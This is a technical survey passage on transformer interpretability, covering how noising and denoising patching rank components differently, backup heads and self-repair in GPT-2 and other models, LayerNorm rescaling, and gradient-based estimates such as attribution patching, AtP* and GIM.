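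Causal-inference researchers use the term "recanting witness" for a variable that feeds both a path of interest and a route around it. They have shown that standard experiments can't isolate the effect along such a path. In a transformer, the residual stream before each component is a recanting witness because it feeds both the component and the skip connection around it.

### When the two rankings agree

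Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, when the later layers compute a smooth function,

INT = δM · H · δB.

Here δM is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δB is the change in its bypass, and H is the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later layers, averaged over the region the four runs span. INT is zero if the component's output or the bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant) over that region. An affine function has no curvature, so a given change to one term has the same effect whatever the other terms are.

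Suppose the output is A + B + A × B, where A and B are both 0 on the corrupted prompt and s on the clean one. Noising A lowers the output by s + s², denoising A raises it by s, and INT is s². At s = 1 the two effects are 2 and 1. At s = 0.1 they are 0.11 and 0.10, a difference that would hardly change a ranking. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the outputs of six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values and found that the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as expected when δM changes and δB stays fixed.

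Similar prompts should therefore give similar rankings. To check, they patched every head in both directions on several tasks and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of average effects:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| John and Mary, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
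| John and Mary, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| John and Mary, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The prompts for subject–verb agreement differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The prompts with three unrelated names differ in every name and in whether any name occurs twice.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploration, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a finished circuit. Close prompts make the two rankings agree more, but a high correlation can mean that both directions have missed the same components. When the names merely swap places, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so patching reveals little about the heads that detect repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that both rankings would then have left those heads out.

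A related problem is that a circuit-finding method can score well on some benchmarks without being tested on the kind of interaction that hides backup heads. These benchmarks use Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that the right circuit is known in advance. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component then affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the prompts, as when it compares two counts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in 129 compiled programs from the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases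 where patching changed the output.

### What each ranking leaves out

For the main comparison they used 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. These are some of the heads in the circuit:

| Head | Group | PIE | Rank by PIE | NIE | Rank by NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
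| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 | −0.368 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 0.309 | 5 | 0.177 | 15 | −0.132 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 0.257 | 6 | 0.110 | 21 | −0.146 |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 | 12 | −0.024 | 128 | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 | 0.544 |
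| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | 0.451 |

The four backups in the table are the ones that behave most like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. By contrast, several of the heads that detect the repeated name rank in the top ten under noising but have almost no effect under denoising.

This happens because the corrupted prompt contains different names, such as Anna, Tom and Peter. Denoising head 3.0 inserts the signal that a name has occurred twice, but the name movers in that run can copy only those three names, so the patch doesn't shift the prediction between "Mary" and "John". A head can raise "Mary" there only if its own output contains "Mary". With these prompts, ranking by PIE comes close to ranking heads by whether they write the answer, while ranking by NIE favours the heads that signal which name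 the name movers should avoid.

Some of the ranks are less striking than they look. Heads are ranked from the most positive effect to the most negative, so 9.6 is 142nd because noising it improves the model's performance. By absolute size, its effect would rank ninth among the circuit's 26 heads, although its sign suggests that the head does harm. Head 9.0 is 128th with an effect of −0.024, but tiny differences separate dozens of heads in that part of the list. The effects are also averages over prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than its mean.

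Combining the top 26 heads from each list is a reasonable remedy. By the published ranks, the noising list contains 19 of the circuit's heads and the denoising list 14, and together they contain 23. The three missing heads are the two negative name movers and backup 11.2, whose effects are so negative that ranking by absolute value would have found them. The combined list could contain up to 19 heads from outside the circuit, so its heads are only candidates.

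### Interactions within groups

INT compares one head with everything else. For groups of heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a cross-interaction. For a pair, this is the I(A, B) from the first section, which is positive when the two heads are redundant.

Noising S-inhibition head 8.6 alone lowers the metric by 1.214, and noising induction head 5.5 alone lowers it by 1.082. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so noising both lowers the metric by 1.793. The induction head works largely by passing information to the S-inhibition heads, so when 8.6 is noised, one fewer head can use that information. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repeated name.

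The cross-interactions with the negative name movers are all positive. Noising head 10.7 alone raises the logit difference by 1.249. Its cross-interaction with 8.6 is 0.630, so without 8.6, noising 10.7 raises the logit difference by only 0.619. This fits the earlier account that these heads suppress whatever name the model is about to predict. Without 8.6, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so 10.7 has less to suppress.

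The single effects of the circuit's 26 heads add up to 5.66, while noising all 26 together has an effect of about 4.75. The sum is larger because it counts some effects more than once along the chains from detecting the repeated name to avoiding it, and this overcounting outweighs the undercounting from redundancy among the name movers and their backups.

Noising all 144 heads costs only 3.68, which is less than noising the 26. Treat the circuit and the other 118 heads as two groups with a cross-interaction of −2.52. The effect of noising the 118 alone then works out at 1.45:

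4.75 + 1.45 − 2.52 = 3.68.

So the other heads help while the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is noised, noising them as well improves the logit difference by 4.75 − 3.68 = 1.07. Only attention heads can carry names to the last word, so when every head's output comes from a prompt with other names, the model should have no preference between "Mary" and "John" on average. The loss of 3.68 would then be the entire original logit difference, and noising the circuit alone must leave the model preferring "John" by about 1.07. This preference fairly clearly comes from the remaining heads. They still run on the clean prompt, in which John appears twice, and they push towards "John" when the circuit isn't there to suppress it.

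### Which backups respond to the name movers

The cross-interaction also shows how far each documented backup depends on the name movers. Adding it to the backup's separate effect gives the effect that remains after the three name movers are noised:

| Backup | Effect alone | Cross-interaction with the name movers | Effect after noising them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.596 | 0.237 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.260 | 0.312 |
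| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.274 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.028 | 0.364 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.017 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | 0.009 | −0.015 |
| 10.10 | 0.113 | −0.015 | 0.098 |

The last three heads in this order hardly respond, and the confidence interval for 10.10 includes zero. These three are among the four heads that look most like name movers. Head 11.2, which favours "John" in the intact model, responds most strongly.

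These results fit poorly with the idea that a negative INT marks a backup. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative INT but barely respond to the loss of the name movers, while 11.2 has an INT of 0.002 and responds the most. INT combines a head's interactions with the whole rest of the model, so it can't identify which component the head interacts with, and opposite interactions can cancel. The backups also don't explain much of the −2.281 for head 9.9, since its largest cross-interaction with any one of them is 0.146. Some of the remainder may come from the negative name movers. They suppress a name by attending to where it occurred earlier, and "Mary" never occurred in the corrupted run, so they wouldn't counteract 9.9 there when it writes "Mary".

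*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a score that placed the eight backups above most other heads. This seems to conflict with the other result, but both can be true because a ranking depends only on order. A backup with a tiny interaction can still rank high if most other heads have an even smaller one.

The experiments also used different measures. The co-ablation score is the unsigned size of the change across the whole vocabulary, whereas the cross-interactions above measure only shifts between "Mary" and "John". A head that began to raise both names equally would affect the first measure but not the second.

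The studies also used different replacement values. The co-ablation study set heads to zero in its main test, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted outputs from a prompt with other names, so their name movers still copied a name, but the wrong one. McDougall and colleagues found that something in the name movers' output other than the name itself suppresses the backups. If the inserted outputs still contain that signal, some backups would stay inactive, and I(A, B) would be small because of the replacement rather than because the heads are unrelated. However, the co-ablation score worked even better with mean ablation, which counts against this explanation because an average output should also contain the signal.

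The original label may have been applied too loosely. Wang and colleagues' threshold didn't require a head's effect to have grown, so a head that always contributes a little would pass.

### Heads that help in one state and hurt in another

Noising head 11.2 raises the logit difference by 0.359 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.237 after the name movers are removed. The head is harmful in the first case and helpful in the second, so a list with one number per head will have the wrong sign for one of them.

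The negative name movers show a milder version of this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) mentions the hypothesis that they hedge against overconfident errors, in which case their effect should shrink when the model is less confident. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) used mean ablation on the same groups of heads. Ablating the two negative name movers alone improved the logit difference by 2.270, but ablating them together with the three name movers improved it by only 0.136. If the effects were additive, ablating the name movers alone would reduce the logit difference by 2.134, far more than the 5 per cent drop that Wang and colleagues observed.

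These experiments compare two states, present and removed. They can't tell whether a compensating component switches on at some point or adjusts gradually all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by weakening the upstream signal in steps. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether factual statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect. The researchers moved these neurons along a scale, λ, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation from the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. At each step they measured what a later component contributed to the verdict. Within that range the contribution was close to a straight line:

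contribution = own + γ × λ.

"Own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the upstream neurons, and γ is its response to them. A hypothetical component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 when λ is 0 and +4 when λ is −1. Its contribution rises because it counteracts an upstream signal that is being reduced and then reversed, not because it switches on. If own were 3 instead, its contribution in the intact model would be zero, and a single-site ranking would place it among the irrelevant components.

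Of the 81 later components that the upstream neurons could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines predicted contributions at half-steps held out of the fit, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the upstream signal weakened and reversed. The size of such reversals is less certain than their direction, because the sweep included doses well beyond a full swap, where the upstream neurons take values outside their natural range. The share of negative slopes doesn't generalise, because the researchers picked components that write words for truth or falsity.

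On the John and Mary circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted a line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is mostly this standing opposition, observed when an ablation removes the signal all at once. A half-step test can support a smooth response over a sudden switch but, as they acknowledge, it can't rule out other smooth curves. Their scale helps explain why studies disagree about the same heads. Zero ablation and mean ablation fall at points on the scale that vary from prompt to prompt, so two experiments that both "remove" a head may be measuring different parts of the line.

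### Sharing out an interaction

Shapley values, which come from game theory, reduce all this to one number per component. Imagine removing the components one after another. Note how far the output falls when a particular component goes, and average that over every possible order of removal. With two components, A goes first in half of the orders and costs E(A). In the other half it goes second and costs E(A) + I(A, B). Its Shapley value is therefore

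E(A) + I(A, B) / 2.

In larger sets, each interaction is divided equally among the components involved. If we treat a head and the rest of the model as the two parts, the head's value is the average of NIE and PIE. That gives 1.43 for head 9.9 and 0.27 for head 3.0, so neither head is overlooked.

The method also credits redundant groups for their interaction. In the zero-ablation figures from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, it splits the interaction of 0.72 equally between the name movers and the backups. This raises the name movers' value from 0.28 to 0.64 and the backups' from 0.30 to 0.66.

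But components can get equal Shapley values when they combine in very different ways. Suppose A and B each go from 1 to 0 when removed. Each gets a Shapley value of one half whether the output is (A + B)/2, max(A, B) or A × B. Removing one component halves the output in the first case, leaves it unchanged in the second and reduces it to 0 in the third, so stopping the behaviour completely requires removing both components in the first two cases but only one in the third.

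Averaging is even worse for a head whose effect changes sign. With the three name movers treated as a single unit, the value for 11.2 is the average of −0.359 and 0.237, or −0.061, which makes the head look almost irrelevant even though its effect is substantial in both states.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* keeps redundant and cooperative shares separate. Besides the redundant groups described earlier, its ten heads included a mostly cooperative pair, in the earliest part of the circuit, in which one head builds on the other. The computation took about 21 minutes on one CPU. Ten heads have only 1,024 possible combinations, though, while the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

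## Later layers that compensate for an ablated layer

The name movers and their backups are heads in one small model, studied on one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". When they ablated an attention layer (all the heads at one depth), a later attention layer could contribute more to the answer than it had before. They named this effect after the Hydra, a monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones.

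### Two ways to measure a layer's importance

To measure a layer's direct effect, McGrath and colleagues took the layer's output vector at the last position and passed it through the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into logits. The direct effect was the resulting logit for the token that the intact model ranks highest, minus the average logit across the vocabulary. They held the final normalisation fixed so that the layers' direct effects add.

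They measured the total effect as the drop in the same logit under resample ablation. They averaged over 15 replacement prompts because the result varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. The total effect was expected to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution to the answer and may also break later layers that use its output. The two measures correlated poorly except in late layers, so they rank the layers differently.

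The disagreement is easy to explain for early layers, which had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as one would expect if they mainly supply information to later layers. It was harder to explain why ablating the later layers had little effect, even though they directly pushed the output strongly towards the answer.

### Ablating attention layer 18

To find which layers compensate for an ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every other layer. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, which normally contributes a lot to the answer. Its direct effect fell to about zero on average, while attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than in the intact model. The contributions of the other later attention layers hardly changed.

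Many of the later MLP layers, by contrast, had been lowering the answer's logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Both responses raise the answer's logit, but they have different implications for a ranking, as a toy network from the paper shows. Its output is x + f, where x is the ablated layer's contribution, normally equal to u, and f is what a later layer adds.

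| Later layer | Normal output | Output after setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | u − u = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Backup: f = 0 if x = u, otherwise f = u | u + 0 = u | 0 + u = u |

In both rows, x has a direct effect of size u and a total effect of zero. With erasure, the direct effect overstates the ablated layer's importance, because that layer never made any difference to the output. With a backup, the ablated layer supplied the entire output in the intact model, so the total effect understates its importance. Since both measures are the same in the two rows, only the later layer's behaviour in the intact model can distinguish them.

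Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backups in GPT-2 small, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout. The result shows that compensation can arise without dropout, though dropout could still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues make the stronger claim that their result disproves the dropout explanation. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident, which would reward spare capacity much as dropout does.

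### How much of the loss comes back

For each layer and prompt, McGrath and colleagues ablated the layer and added up the resulting changes in the direct effects of all later layers. If the ablated layer had a direct effect of D and the later changes add up to C, the answer's logit changes by about C − D. They fitted a line to C against D across prompts, where a slope of 1 would mean that the later layers fully compensate for the ablation.

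The slope was below 1 for every layer after the 13th of 32. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, attention and MLP layers together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. A middle layer with a direct effect of 1 would therefore have a total effect of about 0.3.

The fit was best at layer 23, where the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the later response. Almost all of the response there came from weaker erasure, meaning that later layers subtracted less, with little sign of a replacement taking over. This breakdown suggests that weaker erasure explains the close fit, although the paper credits the Hydra effect. Stronger attention played the larger part after ablations in earlier layers, but by layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor.

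### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. Their main experiment used a million tokens from The Pile, the training data of the Pythia models. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

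Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, and ablating it removes that effect but lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This is the net change in what later components contribute, so if some contribute 0.3 less because they depend on the head and others contribute 0.3 more to compensate, measured self-repair is zero.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average but varied greatly between tokens. On some it was negligible, and on others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M often had a sizeable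 direct effect, but that effect did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit when the head was ablated. Rushing and Nanda had thought that smaller ablations might give cleaner results than ablating whole layers, but the results were no cleaner.

### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no other attention or MLP layer comes afterwards to compensate. The only thing left is LayerNorm, the normalisation that divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the divisor falls to S′ and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. For a head in that position,

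change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose a token has a logit of 10, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is then 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The rescaling offsets 0.19 of the drop, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablation shrinks the residual stream because components often write in similar directions, while a replacement from unrelated text rarely points in the same direction as the other outputs. They examined one head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. Ablating it shrank the stream on 91 per cent of the tokens they examined with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. With zero ablation, the rescaling sometimes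 raised the right token's logit even though the removed head had supported that token.

They estimate that LayerNorm restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but warn against taking this figure literally. Dividing by direct effects close to zero produced extreme values, so they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. Ahmad and colleagues, whose dose experiments treated self-repair as the release of a standing opposition, attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response they audited to renormalisation. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first is a share of a head's direct effect and the second is a share of the response of selected later components.

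Given the rescaling result, much self-repair could be a side effect of putting the model into a state it would never normally reach. Rushing and Nanda take this possibility seriously but don't think it explains all self-repair. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested a related idea in an image model by comparing ablations with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block computed. The compensation depended on what the block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

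### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also traced the weaker erasure in MLP layers to individual neurons, which behave much like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. In each of four models, they ablated one late head and ranked the neurons in the final MLP layer by how much each repaired. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the top neuron alone restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the tokens they tested. The top neuron often differed from one text to another. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Ranking neurons by average repair could therefore give a low score to neurons that account for much of the repair on particular prompts.

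Roughly 40 per cent of the neurons changed by a non-negligible amount, many in opposite directions. Rushing and Nanda point out that counting only the neurons with the largest positive changes can overstate the layer's total repair, because smaller negative changes in other neurons partly cancel them.

Ahmad and colleagues tried to predict from the weights alone which later components would respond to an ablation. For 81 neurons and other directions in four models, they measured how closely what each one writes aligns with what each later component reads. Components with closer alignment tended to respond more strongly (rank correlation 0.73). However, alignment correlated about as well with the components' ordinary contributions in the intact model, so it doesn't specifically identify repair.

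Rushing and Nanda offer a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers may each reduce the error left in the current prediction. If an earlier head has already done a task, a later head that could do it would do less. Ablating the earlier head leaves the task for the later one. In support, they found heads that wrote less when they received their own output as part of their input. The backup name movers also began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, later layers did not seem to compensate for ablated previous token heads or induction heads, though Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal.

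### Less repair in larger models

The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the John and Mary task and split the repair into separate terms:

loss at the output = direct contribution removed − weaker suppression − extra help from other components − rescaling.

When the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name were ablated in GPT-2 XL, the compensation totaled 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLP layers, leaving about 0.14 for rescaling.

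They then compared six Pythia models after removing the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits, from each. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, the repair was about 0.55 logits, so the output ended up slightly better than before. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was still lost. One reason is that the smallest model had more suppression to release, since its suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits from the right name's lead, compared with 0.2 in the largest. The other attention heads also compensated for much less in the larger models.

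Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in another model family, OPT, but size can't be the only factor. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70 per cent of the loss in its middle layers, far more than the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model restored here. However, the Chinchilla result is for whole layers on a task involving facts, while the Pythia result is for a few attention heads on a task involving names.

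Their compression experiment also suggests that repair can occur without ablation. They rounded the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads kept running, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the output fell by only 0.54.

### Adjacent layers that partly reverse each other

Later layers can undo part of an earlier layer's work even when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, counting each layer's attention and MLP output together. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If layers only added new information or reinforced what was there, the values should be zero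 or positive.

Across about 100,000 tokens, the average between neighbouring layers was around −0.2 in five of seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Layers further apart mostly had values near zero or above it. The reversal was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and came mostly from MLP layers. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern.

A cosine of −0.2 is large for vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors in that space are almost always close to perpendicular, and even −0.1 would be six standard deviations from the mean. Real layers use far fewer directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also paired neighbouring layers' outputs from different tokens. Compared with those pairs, −0.1 was still about three standard deviations from the mean. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second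 cancels a fifth of what the first wrote.

To check that the next layer was responding to the earlier one, they scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. The next layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. They also approximated the next layer by a linear function and looked at the directions in which the earlier layer had written most strongly. The correction was selective, with responses clustering around −1, where the next layer removed the whole contribution in that direction, and +0.5, where it added half as much again.

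Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a layer writes features for several interpretations and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones. In OLMo 7B, they found that the pattern was absent 5 per cent of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent.

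This is a problem for ranking layers by what they write. Suppose layer 10 adds 2 to the right answer's logit and layer 11 responds by subtracting 1.5, while layer 15 adds 1 that no later layer removes. Layer 10's direct effect is twice layer 15's, although only 0.5 of it survives. Layer 11 looks harmful, but it may only be correcting an overshoot. How often this happens is unknown, because the study measured directions in the residual stream, not effects on the answer. The pattern it found is also strongest in the earlier part of the model, where layers may have little direct effect on the answer.

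Adjacent-layer correction is always active, unlike a backup, and it opposes what the previous layer wrote. It matches the erasure row of the toy table, where the total effect better measures what a layer achieves. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction. This resembles backup behaviour, but they caution that it may come from a separate mechanism. GPT-2 lacks the adjacent-layer pattern, so this correction is unlikely to explain the name mover results.

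### When repair changes the order

Partial repair can leave a ranking unchanged. If later layers restored 70 per cent of every component's effect, all the measured effects would shrink to 30 per cent of their original size and the order would stay the same. A large effect would usually still be visible, as Heimersheim and Nanda note for backups.

The order changes when the share repaired differs between components. Let A and B have direct effects a and b, and let later layers restore shares r and s of them. Ignoring any other influence they have on later layers, A still ranks above B if

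a × (1 − r) > b × (1 − s).

If later layers compensate for 70 per cent of component A's direct effect when it is ablated, and for none of component B's, ablation ranks A above B only if A's direct effect is more than 3.3 times as large. At 90 per cent, it must be more than ten times as large. The name movers in GPT-2 small lose their top ranking this way.

Rushing and Nanda think most circuit searches will still work despite this repair, because a few components tend to matter far more than the rest and researchers only have to decide which ones belong in the circuit. A head with ten times the effect of the others would still have three times their effect after 70 per cent repair. They think the risk is greater for borderline components, and for narrow tasks where later layers fully compensate or overcompensate for the ablation.

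That seems right for a search within one group of similar heads. It is less reassuring for a ranking across a whole model, because the differences in repair are partly systematic. A middle layer with a direct effect of 1 and 70 per cent repair has a net effect of 0.3, so it ranks below a final layer with a direct effect of 0.5, which has no later layers to compensate for it. If later layers really don't compensate for induction heads, those heads will rank too high relative to heads that later layers can replace. Comparisons between models have the same problem. The name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M could look dispensable while heads doing the same job in Pythia-12B look important.

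Ranking components by direct effect avoids the problem of later layers compensating, but it misses early components that work through later ones. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested several such rankings by removing the top components together. Removing the highest contributors changed the model's prediction, while removing the same number of components at random did not. Ranking by absolute size did worst because it included components with large negative contributions, and removing those can raise the target's logit.

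A large gap between a component's direct and total effects is a reason to look at later components. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look identical when the whole component is patched. In the first, component A affects the output only through a later component B. In the second, A also writes directly to the output, and B reads A's signal and amplifies or cancels it. Patching just the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement. If there is an effect, B's contribution in the intact model shows whether B was already cancelling A or was inactive until the ablation.

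## Gradient-based rankings: shared attention and cancelling effects

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every site. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion sites in Chinchilla 70B, treating each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt as a separate site. Attribution patching is the usual gradient-based estimate at that scale.

An estimated ranking can go wrong in two ways. The estimate may be far from the effect that exact patching would measure, which a better estimate would fix. The single-site effect may also be uninformative, as it was for the redundant heads in GPT-2 small, in which case a better estimate doesn't help.

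### One gradient for every site

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats a patch as a small change to one activation and assumes that the metric responds to it in a straight line. For noising, this gives

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric at the clean activation.

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes, including the effect of the resulting changes in later layers. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. One run on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every site at once. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

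Attention shows where the straight line fails. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, which gives each of those positions a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted average of the positions' value vectors. If only one score x changes and the others stay fixed, that position's weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) when x is measured relative to the others. Suppose the metric is simply this weight:

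| Clean score | Corrupted score | Exact drop | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.878 | 0.020 |

In the first row, the curve is nearly straight between the two scores, so the estimate is accurate. In the second row, the clean score lies on the flat top of the curve, where the gradient is only 0.0025. Multiplying it by the change of 8 gives 0.020, so the estimate misses almost 98 per cent of the effect. This is the first kind of error, since exact patching would find the site.

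Kramár and colleagues correct this error by recalculating the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, this recovers the full 0.878. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two further runs of the model. They tested the method on Pythia-12B with a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, patching in activations from a prompt about Beijing. Many of the sites that plain attribution patching had missed were queries and keys, and most of the improvement for attention came from this correction.

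### Two positions with the same signal

Suppose a head reads three positions with attention scores 4, 4 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The first two positions hold the same signal, and on the corrupted prompt each would score −4.

| Scores | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.991 |
| −4, 4, 0 | 0.000, 0.982, 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −4, −4, 0 | 0.018, 0.018, 0.965 | 0.035 |

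Noising one score lowers the output by only 0.009, because softmax moves the lost attention to the other position, which supplies the same value. Noising both scores lowers it by 0.956. The interaction is therefore about 0.938, close to the pure max(A, B) case. It arises inside a single head, without backup elsewhere in the model.

The gradient is tiny too. For one attention score it is

gradient = attention weight × (value at that position − output),

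or 0.495 × (1 − 0.991) = 0.0045. Multiplied by the change of 8, it gives an estimate of 0.036. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, prove that the gradient is close to zero whenever all the positions with substantial weight contribute about equally to the output. Any earlier component that helped to set those scores through the queries and keys will look unimportant as well.

Recalculating the softmax doesn't help here, because it would replace the estimate of 0.036 with the exact single-site effect of 0.009, which is even smaller. Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. That fits this example, though not the saturated one.

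### How GIM changes the gradient

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) leaves the model's forward pass unchanged but calculates the softmax gradient as if attention were more evenly spread. It divides the attention scores by a temperature, set to 2 in the experiments, and recomputes the weights. In the example, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the average value falls to 0.937. Using the formula above, the gradient then rises from 0.0045 to 0.030 and the estimate from 0.036 to 0.237.

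That is much further from the exact single-site effect of 0.009. But the combined score of the two positions rises from 0.072 to 0.475, about half of their joint effect. GIM is best understood as an attempt to reduce the second kind of error. It gives up accuracy about the effect of changing one site alone in order to credit sites that matter together. The method is rough, since the temperature changes every attention gradient, whether or not there is redundancy, and the gradient would still be zero if all three positions held the same value.

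GIM also holds the scaling factor of layer normalisation fixed, so the gradient excludes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found after ablations. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two variables. For an output A × B, multiplying each variable by its gradient would credit both A and B with the whole product. Halving the gradients makes the two credits add up to the output.

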